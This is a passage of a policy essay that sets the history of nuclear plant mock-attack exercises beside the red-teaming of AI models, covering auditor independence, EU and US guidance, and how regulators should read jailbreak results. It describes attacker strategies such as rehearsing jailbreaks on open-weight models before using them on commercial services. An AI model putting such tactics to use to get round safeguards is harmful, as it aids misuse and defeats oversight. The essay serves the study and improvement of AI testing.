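That could have happened. Plants had years to learn from each other's failures, and the restored programme gave them credit for what reactor operators might do to limit the damage. But it also stopped them from using extra guards, which should have made the exercises harder for them to win. If Jackson's reading is right, some of the 27 had weaknesses but did not lose, so the rate of losses need not have fallen so steeply. If the rate was the same before and after the cancellation, about 21 of the 57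 plants lost.

GAO's figure of 36% of inspections is therefore the safer one for the whole programme. It is still a bad result for sites that knew the date and had often reinforced their guards.

The word "meltdown" also needs some care, because inspectors stopped each scenario once the attackers reached their targets, and nobody calculated whether operators could have saved the reactor. Jackson warned against inferring core damage from the results, but Orrik told the newspaper that at one reactor the attackers had reached enough equipment to cause a core melt.

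### Embarrassment, expense and the law

Lyman says the results embarrassed the industry, which then pushed the NRC to cancel the programme. Three NRC security specialists in Dallas gave a similar account at the time, writing that the industry had called the exercises expensive and encouraged the agency to drop them. Rosano confirmed part of this, saying that some companies resented spending a great deal on exercises they thought the NRC had no authority to require.

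In her letter to Markey, Jackson gave two reasons: the agency's shrinking resources and the wish to reduce unnecessary burden on the plants. The first is hard to take seriously when the NRC would have saved only $90,000 a year, even if that figure leaves out salaries. The second is more plausible, because Orrik estimated that a plant spent $140,000 to $800,000 preparing for an exercise. At about eight visits a year, the industry would have saved roughly $1 million to $6 million annually, far more than the NRC.

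The people in charge also seem to have paid very little attention to the decision. The commissioners never voted on it. A branch of the agency proposed the cut during the annual budget process, senior managers approved it, and nobody pointed it out to the commissioners when they approved the budget. These events are consistent with either a conspiracy to suppress the results or ordinary cost-cutting.

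The panel that reviewed the dissents gave a better argument for stopping. Gillespie, Ten Eyck and Beach (1998), in *Ad-Hoc Review Panel Report on the Differing Professional View*, explained that the NRC enforced only each plant's approved security plan. Most plants complied with their plans, but some could not show that they would defeat the attackers in the design basis threat. When an exercise exposed such a gap, the repair usually went beyond what the plan required. The panel thought this might amount to a "backfit", a new requirement for an already licensed plant, which the NRC normally has to justify before imposing.

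The exercises pressured companies to spend money that the NRC may have had no right to demand. This was a real legal problem, but it did not necessarily require the NRC to stop the exercises while solving it. The NRC's own auditors had described the problem in 1987, and its staff had discussed changing the rules as recently as 1996. The director responsible for reactors accepted all of the panel's recommendations except the one to end the exercises.

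The documents support the claim that industry pressure contributed to the cancellation. They don't show how much of that pressure came from embarrassment and how much from cost, and a plant that fails an exercise usually faces both. One manager's account suggests that plants that did well objected less. Jack Wallace, security manager at San Onofre in California, which had passed, told the newspaper that the programme was excellent and that his company had never complained about the cost.

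### From restoration to the law of 2005

The restored exercises were stricter in one respect. Rosano told the commissioners in the NRC's *Briefing on Safeguards Performance Assessment* (1999) that plants could now use only the guards promised in their security plans. Back-up guards had to join the fight from wherever they were when it began, even the cafeteria. GAO dates the ban on extra guards to November 2000, so the NRC may have applied it unevenly at first. Rosano added that many plants kept more guards than promised throughout the year, for example to cover sickness, so some of the extra guards in the earlier exercises were also there on ordinary days.

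Meanwhile the staff were planning a replacement in which plants would run their own tests while NRC inspectors watched. Each plant would hold small drills every quarter and a large exercise every two years instead of every eight. A new regulation would also require plants to fix the weaknesses they found, which would have closed the gap the panel had identified.

Orrik dissented again in February 1999. According to an NRC index, he objected that the staff's recommendations were weak and would make counter-terrorism less effective. Lyman says that Orrik's second dissent attacked the industry's proposal for self-run exercises as "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping". If Lyman means the February document, its target was the NRC staff's plan, though both plans centred on self-run exercises. The industry's trade association, NEI, sent the NRC two drafts of a self-assessment programme between April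 and June 2000, according to NRC slides. In July 2001 the NRC (2001) announced a one-year trial of licensee-run testing as a possible replacement for its own exercises.

The attacks of September 11 came two months later, and the NRC suspended its exercises. Lyman credits Markey with getting the exercises written into law in 2005. The law requires the NRC to "conduct security evaluations" that include them. It also requires the agency to mitigate any conflict of interest that could influence the result, as far as the agency considers "necessary and appropriate".

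The law made it much harder to cancel the exercises quietly, as happened in 1998, because the NRC can no longer drop them as a budget item. But the agency still has wide discretion to change how the exercises work.

### The changes of 2018 to 2026

The NRC made the later changes in several steps, which NRC staff set out in their February 2026 paper and Safford's April memorandum completes.

| Date | Step |
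|---|---|
| October 2018 | Commissioners ask for a plan with one NRC-run exercise and one inspected exercise run by the licensee in each three-year cycle |
| May 2019 | Staff submit the plan, which cuts the NRC-run exercises from two to one |
| May 2024 | Commissioners approve it |
| January 2026 | The plan takes effect at the start of a new cycle |
| February 2026 | Staff propose going back to two NRC-run exercises, in one visit, and no longer inspecting a licensee's exercise |
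| April 2026 | Commissioners keep the January arrangement for this cycle but give licensees a larger role in writing scenarios; afterwards, the NRC is to observe a single licensee-run exercise |
| June 2028 | Staff's plan for the transition is due |

The current cycle runs to the end of 2028, so the first plants would presumably move to the new system in 2029, a little later than Nuclear News reported.

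Until then, plants can choose to write their own scenarios. The NRC picks the target sets, the direction of the attack and the attackers' capabilities. The plant then turns these into a detailed mission, which the NRC must approve. NRC staff expect most, if not all, plants to choose this option. They modelled it on emergency drills, for which plants already write the scenarios.

The later step goes much further. The commissioners told the staff to prepare for "moving away from" the mock attackers and laser equipment the NRC now provides. They also asked for cheaper ways to inspect the licensees' exercises in the meantime, such as sending fewer inspectors and watching only a sample of the guards, attackers and controllers.

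Lyman points out that the commissioners chose an option the staff had not offered them, and the February paper confirms this. The staff wanted to stop watching licensee-run exercises, but the commissioners decided that in future the NRC would watch only those.

### The case for letting plants run the exercises

Of the NRC's three main arguments, cost is the easiest to check. NRC staff estimated that their February proposals would cut security inspections of all kinds from 287 hours per plant per year to between 149 and 170. Force-on-force inspections alone would fall from 131 hours to between 48 and 69. (Nuclear News mistakenly gave the figures for all security inspections as the force-on-force hours.) The staff seem to have compared the usual hours under the old programme with the minimum hours under the new one, so the real saving may be smaller.

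Much of the saving comes from having plants write the scenarios. NRC staff expect to spend 32 hours reviewing a plant's version, compared with 96 hours writing their own. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says that the reforms as a whole need about half the previous resources and that the agency keeps its authority to approve scenarios.

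The second argument is that people would learn more from the exercises. Jeremy Groom, then acting head of the NRC's reactor office, told Nuclear News that both sides would think more about what an exercise could teach them if nobody was declared the winner. The staff also suggest that plants that help design an exercise may be more willing to try conditions the NRC has not tested.

Groom's third argument was that plants know their facilities better than the NRC does, so their involvement should make the scenarios more realistic. Plants do know their buildings better, and an attacker with an insider's help would have some of the same knowledge. But this only makes the scenarios more realistic if the plant uses its knowledge to test its own weaknesses. A security manager who knows about a blind spot behind the turbine hall can write a scenario that exploits it or one that avoids it.

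The NRC has a fourth argument, based on past exercises, which it has not made much of. Lyman contrasts licensee-run exercises with those of the 1990s, when he says the NRC provided the attackers. But Jackson told Markey that the licensees had supplied both the guards and the attackers, and that the NRC and its contractor "never ran the drills". GAO's description agrees with hers. So plants have staffed their own mock attacks before, and they still lost at least once in 36% of inspections.

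The NRC did choose the targets in the 1990s. Its team, which included contractors skilled in counter-terrorism, looked for the most vulnerable areas of each plant and worked out the scenarios with the licensee. The choice of targets may matter more than who plays the attacker, at least when the defences are weak. Groom said that the NRC would still pick the target under the new system. If it also keeps the choice of route and weapons after 2028, licensee-run exercises could still expose serious weaknesses. The April memorandum leaves that decision to the transition plan.

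### The case against

Critics object mainly to the conflict of interest. A plant that writes the scenario and supplies the attackers and controllers can make the exercise easier in many ways, most of which an observer wouldn't see. Even without cheating, someone whose budget depends on the result will tend to choose the better-guarded of two routes that look equally reasonable on paper.

The staff themselves warned that scenarios written by plants could vary in quality, and that people might doubt the independence of a test that the tested party had helped design. NRC approval is meant to deal with this, but a reviewer with 32 hours can more easily spot a bad scenario than think of a better one that the plant left out.

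In 1998, Wallace compared his own drills at San Onofre to a practice session and the NRC's visit to "the big game". He said the plant hired consultants and ran mock attacks several times a year, with one or two scenarios where the NRC might bring five or six. Orrik reported that other security managers had told him they could not justify the cost of training and analysis to their companies without the prospect of another NRC visit. On this view, an outside test is useful even before it takes place, because security managers can cite it to justify spending.

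The industry had asked for this change long before the current reforms. *Nuclear Plant Security on the 15th Anniversary of 9/11* (Lyman, 2016) reports that NEI had called for owner-run exercises to replace the NRC's, and that even a former commissioner otherwise sympathetic to NEI had not supported the idea. NEI complained at the time that the mock attackers kept inventing tactics too sophisticated for the design basis threat. An NRC task force examined the complaint and found the tactics consistent with the threat and within the abilities of real terrorists. Lyman added that new tactics were the main remaining source of surprise, because by then the NRC announced its exercises two years ahead. Plants that design their own mock attacks will have little reason to include such tactics.

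Lyman also calls the April decision "legally dubious". The law requires the NRC to conduct the evaluations, and watching a licensee's exercise is arguably less than that. A defender of the decision could reply that the exercise would be only one part of an evaluation the NRC still conducts, and that the law does not specify who must supply the attackers. The law's wording on conflicts of interest is harder to answer, because the change would create a conflict that the present system was designed to reduce. However, that wording leaves the remedy largely to the agency's judgement.

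The NRC's lawyers had no objection to the staff's paper in January 2026, but that is little help to the commissioners because the paper proposed two exercises run by the NRC. The legal question may not become pressing until the staff present their plan in 2028. In September 2026, Lyman reported that the NRC was also eliminating the office that has overseen plant security since the September 11 attacks, which makes it less clear who will observe the exercises.

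In the four years before the April decision, only 5 of 140 exercises were ineffective. The programme was hardly embarrassing the industry any more, yet the industry still wanted to control it. This also changes how one should read the events of 1998, because expense and inconvenience seem to be enough to produce pressure on a test, even when most of the tested parties pass. The pressure persisted, but resistance to it was strong after the press reports of 1998 and the attacks of 2001 and weak when few people were paying attention.

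### Findings without consequences

A test improves security only if someone repairs the weaknesses it finds, no matter who runs it. In the 1990s the NRC was slow to put its findings in writing. It aimed to send each plant a report within 30 to 45 days of an exercise, but according to GAO it missed this target for 46 of 76 reports, and the average report took 98 days. Plants then had an average of 51 days to make permanent repairs, so a weakness could have only a temporary remedy for almost five months.

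The delay was less dangerous than it sounds, because inspectors told the plant the results before they left. If a problem was severe, the plant had to protect the weak spot immediately with a temporary measure. The permanent repair still suffered, and perhaps the lessons did too, since people forget the details of an exercise long before the third month.

The NRC issued no violations for the weaknesses it found, because the plants had been following their approved plans. Jackson said that the plants had nevertheless corrected every weakness, but one of the dissenting inspectors told Gillespie and colleagues that some plants had later dropped the extra measures. Both statements can be true, since a plant can correct a weakness and later undo the correction.

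GAO found a similar problem in the NRC's annual security inspections, which were separate from the mock attacks. Inspectors recorded 72 security violations in 2000 and 2001 and classified them all as "non-cited". A plant did not have to reply in writing to a non-cited violation, and inspectors did not routinely check that the plant had fixed it.

Some of these violations were serious. An inspector found that a guard had slept on duty for more than half an hour. At another plant, an officer who was the only protection for an area falsified logs to show that he had checked its doors and barriers when he was elsewhere. At a third, guards let people into the protected area without searching them, even though two detectors had found metal in their clothing.

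The sleeping guard counted as a minor matter because nobody had attacked while he was asleep and inspectors had not caught guards sleeping there more than twice in the past year. Under the first criterion, nearly every security lapse is minor unless an attack happens during it. The NRC's public website continued to list the plant as meeting its security objectives.

The NRC told GAO that these were relatively minor issues and that its approach encouraged plants to find and correct their own problems. This principle is fair and works well in aviation, where pilots report their own mistakes. GAO replied that NRC inspectors, not the plants, had found these problems. The NRC checked a sample of corrections every two years, but the sample also covered reactor safety and emergency planning, so it might include no security problems.

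Findings also did not reach other plants that could have used them. The NRC's regional offices kept the annual inspection reports, and headquarters received one only when a plant disputed it. A weakness that inspectors found in Pennsylvania could therefore remain at a similar plant in Texas without anyone at either plant or headquarters knowing of the connection. Sending findings to a central office is not enough either. All nine vulnerabilities reported by TSA's inspectors were formally unresolved in 2018.

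### Who controls the testing of AI

AI developers commission most of the red-teaming of their own models and usually decide what to publish about it. This is roughly as if each nuclear plant hired its own attackers, chose the scenario and wrote the report. Some developers publish results that reflect badly on them, as Anthropic did with Apollo's advice against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, but readers can't tell how many unflattering results stayed private.

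Several recent proposals would give outsiders a larger role. They differ in who chooses the tester, who sees the result and who can require a repair.

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Anthropic head Dario Amodei committed the company to hosting embedded third-party evaluators. OpenAI head Sam Altman pledged that his company would match this. Embedded evaluators work inside the company over a long period, so they are more likely than visiting testers to see the defences in their normal state.

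The NRC bases resident inspectors at nuclear plants to watch their daily operations. The plants pay for them indirectly, since fees from licensees cover nearly all of the agency's budget, but a plant can't choose or remove its inspector. An evaluator who works inside an AI company under a voluntary pledge depends on the company for access, and will know that the company can end the arrangement. Unless the terms say otherwise, the company also decides who else sees the findings, and nobody outside it can order a fix.

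The White House accord of September 29 has more signatories but the same weakness. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A board committee is at least one step removed from the managers who want to release a product. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force. He said he would name someone to oversee it, but that person could not use the accord to make a company hire a stricter auditor, publish a finding or delay a release.

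State law can go further than a pledge, because a company cannot withdraw from a statutory audit duty, such as the one in Illinois's SB 315, when an audit goes badly. A binding requirement of this kind was also the main thing the 2005 law added to the nuclear exercises. But an audit duty alone does not settle who chooses the auditor. If the developer hires and pays the auditor, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, much as Wackenhut had a reason to please the companies whose plants it guarded.

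The 2025 text of a California bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and take reports of misconduct. This could help expose bad auditors. It would help less when a developer ignores an auditor's sound findings, because enrolment gives nobody the power to order a repair.

The European Union's AI Act is firmer on all three questions. The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts, so it chooses the tester and sees the result. If the evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, and it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market.

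The NRC's experience suggests checking what any audit law requires after a bad result. In the 1990s, its inspectors had access to the plants, chose the targets and saw everything, but they could enforce only what the security plan already said. An AI auditor would be in the same position if the law held a developer only to its own published framework. The developer could follow that framework fully, fail the red team's test and still not be required to fix the problem.

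## What an AI red-team result can tell a regulator

Even a regulator with the power to order repairs has to decide when a test result calls for one. The hard case is a clean result, in which the red team attacked the safeguards and failed. The record of older mock attacks suggests an argument for caution:

1. Mock attacks in older fields often misstated how secure a site or system was.
2. They did so for reasons that investigators could identify.
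3. The same reasons operate when people red-team AI systems.
4. A regulator should therefore not treat a clean AI result as sufficient evidence that the safeguards work.

### How often the older tests misled

The clearest errors came to light when someone repeated a test under better conditions and got a different result. Airport screeners did worse against outside contractors than against local testers, and the FAA's red team got far more simulated bombs through than the local offices did. At Y-12, which had good ratings, three peace activists exposed a broken camera and alarms that staff had ignored.

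It is hard to estimate how often these tests are flawed. GAO and inspectors general tend to investigate programmes they already suspect, so the known cases probably include too many bad tests, and nobody seems to have audited a random sample of mock attacks. The NRC's exercises have had no independent second test since 2004, so the low failure rate of recent years could be about right. The premise that such tests are often flawed is well supported if it means only that people who examined these programmes closely usually found serious errors.

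Most of the errors made the defender look stronger, but some made the attacker look stronger. The 2002 war game, for example, probably overstated how many American ships Red would have sunk. The first premise therefore supports doubt about a result whether it favors the defender or the attacker.

### How well investigators understood the causes

AI testers can learn from the failures of older security tests because the same few causes recur: weak attackers, warned or reinforced defenders, bans on certain tactics, misleading scores, and control by the tested party.

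The evidence that these causes changed the results is strongest where one thing changed and the result changed with it, as when TSA replaced local testers with strangers. It is weaker for the nuclear plants that prepared for their exercises, because the plants chose whether to prepare. It is weaker still for conflicts of interest, because nobody has documented a mock attacker who lost on purpose to protect an employer. A regulator should probably worry more about defenders recognising a test than about attackers losing on purpose.

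### The same errors in AI red-teaming

Each of these causes has already appeared in AI testing. Anthropic's bounty tested a prototype that was too strict for everyday use. Testers with only a chat window could not have discovered that fine-tuning removed a model's safety training. Automated judges miscount successes, and developers commission most tests of their own models.

Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, list further criticisms of in-house red teams. The testers are not sufficiently blinded to information that could bias them, and they favour the developer's own categories of harm over those that users might name. Kennedy and colleagues propose public exercises instead, and describe one with 457 participants. A broad crowd may well notice harms that a company has overlooked. But the participants tried to get bad food advice, faulty travel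 plans and film spoilers out of three models, so the exercise provides little evidence of how the models would respond to someone determined to poison people.

Majumdar and colleagues add that most testing covers only English and that most AI experts fail to consider insiders. Trying another language takes an attacker almost no effort, so an English-only test misses an easy way to attack.

The third premise does not depend much on an analogy with nuclear plants, because there is direct evidence of these errors in AI testing. The older fields mainly add a longer record, which suggests that such errors can last for decades after people know about them. GAO criticised the FAA's testing before 2001, and 15 years later TSA was still using testers whom screeners recognised.

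### Where AI systems differ from guarded sites

The main weakness of the comparison is that AI tests are cheap and repeatable. A nuclear plant now faces one NRC-run exercise every three years, while a program can send a model thousands of attacks overnight. Luck therefore affects an AI result much less, and a developer can rerun the whole test after every update.

But repetition only reduces errors due to chance. If the testers lack a tool that attackers have, even a million attempts won't show whether that tool would work. Also, only automated attacks are easy to run in large numbers. According to Kennedy and colleagues, most of the people who can do expert testing at scale work for the AI companies, so independent experts may be almost as scarce as people who can stage a mock assault on a power plant.

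Attacks are easy to copy, which strengthens the comparison because a missed weakness does more damage. Suppose that 1,000 people try to break a system and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a jailbreak. There is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, but only a 2% chance that a red team of 20 similar people would find a jailbreak. If the person who succeeds publishes the method, the other 999 can use it too.

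An AI developer can sometimes block a known jailbreak within hours, whereas nuclear plants in the 1990s took almost five months on average to make permanent repairs. Fast repair helps against scams, which do a little harm each time and need the model's help repeatedly. It helps much less against weapons, because someone who has copied the instructions keeps them after the repair. Fast changes also make test results go out of date, because the model's filters may be different next month.

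Attackers can also practise on open-weight models, which makes a clean red-team result less reassuring. An attacker can download a model, try thousands of jailbreaks where no company can see, and take the best ones to a commercial service, whereas terrorists cannot rehearse against a copy of a plant with its real guards. Many of the jailbreaks will fail on the commercial service, because its model is different and the attacker could not practise against its filters. But an attacker who starts with good methods needs fewer tries, so account monitoring that cuts off retries protects less against them than against a beginner.

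A company may not notice when a jailbreak works, whereas everyone finds out if terrorists seize a control room. Any harm from the jailbreak may come months later with no obvious link to the model, so a developer with weak safeguards can sincerely believe that they work. A company that keeps its conversation logs can partly remedy this by searching them again when it learns of a new jailbreak, which TSA cannot do with last year's bags. This does not help with open-weight models, which people run on their own computers.

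The third premise still holds despite these differences, with one correction. Bad luck is a smaller problem for AI tests than for nuclear exercises, but overlooking a method of attack is a bigger one.

### How much caution follows

The conclusion is modest. It says that a clean result is not enough, and the NRC never relied on exercises alone either.

A developer might object that no amount of testing would satisfy such a regulator, so a careful company would get no more credit than a careless one. Companies would then have less reason to test. The regulator can avoid this by giving more credit when there is evidence that the red team would have found a weakness if one existed.

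One way to get that evidence is for the developer, or preferably an outsider, to hide ten known flaws in a test version of the safeguards without telling the red team. A clean result on the real version would then mean a good deal if the team had found nine of the planted flaws, but very little if it had found two. Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the count is only a rough guide. But it would help in comparing how well different systems were red-teamed, which CSET points out nobody can yet do.

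### What European rules require

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Their duties include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to identify and reduce systemic risks, roughly those that could cause large-scale harm. This wording does not specify who should attack the model, for how long, or what counts as success.

The details are in the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Under the same EU AI Act article, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so there has been little time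 to see how strictly the Commission will read the code.

The closest American equivalent is the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft that the government's standards agency published in January 2025. Developers do not have to follow its recommendations.

| | *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* | U.S. AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|
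| Skill | Technical expertise and knowledge of the risk, shown for example by a PhD or "three years of work-experience" | Choose testers for "their ability to succeed at the determined task" |
| Time | "At least 20 business days" suits most evaluations | Compare the team's time with a real attacker's and make up for any gap |
| Access | Adequate access, including to the version with "the fewest safety mitigations implemented" | "At least as much information about the model" as an attacker would have |
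| Independence | Outside evaluators with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer, with exceptions | Consider independence, and avoid "incentives that conflict with their red-teaming goal" |

The European code's qualifications for testers fit researchers better than attackers. A virologist with a PhD can judge whether an answer is dangerous but may be bad at jailbreaking. Elsewhere, the code partly makes up for this by requiring testers to be at least as skilled as the relevant misusers at getting results from the model, but the developer writes the scenarios that determine who those misusers are.

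The twenty business days also cover designing the test and analysing the results, so less than that is left for running it. The code's glossary describes an outside attacker trying to steal model weights as about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Ten people working full time for three months put in about 600 working days, compared with 100 for a team of five evaluators with 20 days each. Stealing weights and jailbreaking a chatbot are different tasks, but if the code's drafters consider a thief with several months plausible, they should expect some jailbreakers to spend as long.

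The definition of independence is strictly worded, but it leaves unclear whether a testing firm that earns a third of its income from one developer is financially dependent on it. A developer may also skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process. The second is when it searched early for evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is understandable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but a developer in a hurry has little reason to search harder than the code requires.

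Some other provisions of the code address errors from the older fields quite well. Developers must report how they scored each evaluation and what access the testers had. They must also update their report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, before they release a deliberate change that materially undermines their case for the model's safety. This resembles DOE's rule that a site had to keep the defences it was tested with, except that a developer may weaken its defences if it reassesses the risk.

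Developers must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five is too few to check an automated judge. If 1% of the recorded failures are successes that the judge missed, a random sample of five failures has only about a 5% chance of including at least one of them, while a sample of 200 has an 87% chance. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and should whenever a developer relies on a very low success rate.

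### American and British guidance

The U.S. AI Safety Institute draft is better than the European code on who should play the attacker. The draft says that if the red team has less time than a real attacker, the developer should consider giving it extra access or breaking the task into easier pieces to compensate. Military test organisations gave the same justification when officials complained that their red teams knew too much. The draft also suggests waiving terms of service and legal liability for the testers. Its weakness is that the developer decides how well the team matches the attacker and can ignore the advice altogether.

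The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps. The developer first states what its safeguards must prevent, ideally naming the attackers it has in mind and any assumptions it makes. It then lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are enough. Third parties should either gather some of the evidence or assess the developer's. Stating the requirements first makes it harder to run a convenient test and decide afterwards what it proved, although the developer still makes the final decision.

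Evaluators have also begun to write rules for themselves. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, follows a standard called AEF-1 that it wrote with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. It tries to test models with the safeguards on, in a state as close as possible to the one customers will get. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training, to find out what the model could do if someone got past them. Both tests are valuable, but evaluators have no power to require this access.

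None of this guidance sets a pass mark. Under the European code, developers decide for themselves which risks are acceptable. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them between models. It recommends reporting on each major deployment separately, because a company may sell the same model with different safeguards to different customers. It also notes that current evaluations focus on the model and do not cover all the other defences, such as account monitoring.

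Reporting has progressed further for tests of what models can do. In *A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and proposed a standard for disclosing such results, beginning with chemical and biological benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, so it is easier to describe than red-teaming, in which people improvise. Red-teaming needs a similar standard of its own.

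The lack of an agreed procedure has already caused trouble. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, people feared in 2026 that users could get round the safeguards of Fable, an Anthropic model, after its public release. SecureBio says government officials improvised and raised their concerns informally. It works in this field and wants a more durable system, so it is not a neutral source. Still, a regulator with no settled way to weigh a red-team result will probably have to improvise when someone disputes one.

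### Restating a red-team claim

Until there is a common standard, a regulator can rewrite each claim in a fixed form that states what kind of attackers took part, how much time and access they had, what was excluded, which configuration they attacked, how success was scored, and how often they succeeded. Developers usually publish such claims in system cards, which may summarise a long test in one sentence. Anthropic's 2025 bounty is a good example to practise on because the company published many of the details behind the headline result.

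The headline was that attackers had found no universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours. Restated, it becomes:

Over two months, 183 active outside testers spent an estimated average of 16 hours each sending messages to a prototype whose filters were too strict for everyday use. They could not retrain the model or steal its weights. None of them found a single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions.

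The restated claim is less impressive and much more useful. It also makes it easier to see what a regulator would still need to ask:

- How good were the participants at jailbreaking, and how much did they know about the forbidden subjects?
- Did a few people do most of the work? Ten people who spent 200 hours each would be a much better test than 200 people who spent ten.
- How many of the ten questions did the best partial jailbreak answer?
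- How often did the scoring miss a real success?
- How did the filters that customers later got differ from the prototype?
- Would account monitoring have stopped the more persistent attackers?

A regulator could reasonably conclude that a complete jailbreak of this prototype was difficult for part-time outsiders. The result does not support firm conclusions about a full-time team, a jailbreak that gets answers to only the three most dangerous questions, or the product on sale.

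Restating the result of Anthropic's public challenge in this way would show that it does not contradict the bounty result. One of the 339 people counted as participants in the challenge found a universal jailbreak, but the bounty had different participants, questions, feedback and filters.

The same form works for a system card from 2026 or later. If the card does not identify the tested configuration or the scoring rule, the regulator should leave that part of the sentence blank and ask the company to fill it in. Most of the answers should already exist if the company follows the U.S. AI Safety Institute draft, which recommends recording each red team's goal, expertise, resources, access and time. The draft also recommends recording the team's own interpretation of the outcome, which is especially useful because the attackers often know best what stopped them. For example, outsiders would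 know much less about the limits on Van Riper's force in 2002 without his report.

### Using the result in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It begins with a claim, such as "this model will not significantly increase the risk of a biological attack", and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support. A red-team result supports only some of these smaller claims.

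How much a red-team result matters depends on the safety argument it supports. If good tests show that the model has no dangerous knowledge even without its safeguards, a jailbreak would do little harm, so it hardly matters that the red team failed to find one. If the model does have the knowledge, the argument depends on the safeguards, and the red-team evidence has to be much better. The code likewise requires deeper testing the more the developer's decision relies on the model's safeguards.

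The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of a safety case for safeguards against misuse. Red-teamers estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer then puts the estimate into an "uplift model", which calculates how much the AI system would add to the risk of harm once some attackers give up.

Suppose, in a simplified example with invented numbers, that 100 people a year would like the model's help with a weapon. The red team finds that a jailbreak takes about 50 hours. Only ten of the 100 would persist that long. If they succeed and the model's help raises each one's chance of carrying out an attack by one percentage point, the model adds 0.1 attacks a year on average, or one every ten years.

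Now suppose someone posts a working jailbreak online. Getting help from the model then takes almost no effort, and all 100 people can do it until the developer blocks the jailbreak. If their attempts are spread evenly over the year, the expected number of attacks depends heavily on how long the jailbreak keeps working.

| How long a public jailbreak works | Expected additional attacks per year |
|---|---|
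| Never | 0.10 |
| Four weeks | 0.17 |
| Six months | 0.55 |
| All year | 1.00 |

The red team's 50 hours are the same in every row. Someone who knew only that figure could not tell whether the model added one attack every ten years or one every year. The safety case therefore also needs evidence of how quickly the company finds and blocks public jailbreaks. That evidence could come from covert tests of the company's monitoring, records of past repairs, and outside researchers who keep testing the model after release.

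The inputs are guesses to varying degrees. Nobody knows how many people would like to build a weapon or how long they would persist, and an hour of an expert's time is not the same as an hour of a beginner's. If the testers overlooked a jailbreak that takes ten minutes, the figure of 0.1 could be too low by a factor of ten. The calculation is still worth doing, because the developer has to write these assumptions down where others can dispute them. The developer can also use it to estimate which measurement would change the answer most.

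A margin for error should cover some of what remains. The U.S. AI Safety Institute draft suggests a larger margin for risks that are more severe or less certain, and mentions that attackers may learn new ways around the safeguards after release. The European code also requires developers to state the foreseeable conditions in which their justification would no longer hold. In the example above, a developer could write that its justification lapses if a public jailbreak works for more than four weeks, so the regulator would know in advance when to reopen the question.

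A safety case has the same weakness as a scenario that a nuclear plant writes for its own test, because the author wants a particular answer. A company can present ten pieces of evidence that support its case and leave out one that weakens it. The AI Security Institute therefore recommends sharing the justification with third parties for criticism. These reviewers should treat the argument much as a red team treats a system, and look for the assumption that is easiest to break.

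### The risk of telling attackers too much

Developers reasonably object that a full account of a red-team exercise would be close to a set of instructions for attackers, because it would include the jailbreaks that worked, the requests the filters missed and the routes nobody tested.

Nuclear regulation has a workable approach to disclosure, which is to give the details to the regulator and a summary to the public. The NRC knows how many attackers took part in an exercise, what they carried and which target set they went for. The public learns how many exercises took place and, until the recent reforms, how many were effective. Congress receives both a classified and an unclassified report.

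The European system for AI already works in a similar way. Under the code, developers give the AI Office their full report on a model, without redactions unless national security law requires them, and publish a summary where necessary. The EU AI Act protects the trade secrets in these documents. In Britain, according to techUK (2024), the AI Security Institute planned to publish selected results but keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate its tests. It did not intend these results to certify a system as safe.

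Most of the restated claim can be public. A criminal gains almost nothing from learning that 183 people spent 16 hours each on a prototype, or that the scoring rule required detailed answers. Working jailbreaks should stay secret, and so should any untested route that an attacker could easily use. Where the exclusions are sensitive, the public version can replace them with a note that the regulator has a list of them.

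AI developers can also safely publish more over time than nuclear plants can. A plant may keep the same walls for 40 years, so a description of a weak point in them stays dangerous. Once a developer has blocked a jailbreak and checked that variants of it fail, it can often publish the method so that other companies can test their own models against it. The developer should warn those companies first, because a jailbreak that no longer works on one model may still work on another.

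Secrecy means outsiders have to trust the regulator. For example, they could not check whether the NRC had removed weapons from its design basis threat to save the industry money until GAO, which had access to the secret drafts, compared them. An AI regulator that receives confidential red-team reports needs a similar auditor.

The regulator also needs enough staff to read what developers disclose. In a statement introducing the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety rules urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. They expected the rules to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the computing threshold that triggers them. If the unit stays small, developers could disclose everything the code requires and nobody would have time to notice that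 the tested configuration was not the one on sale.
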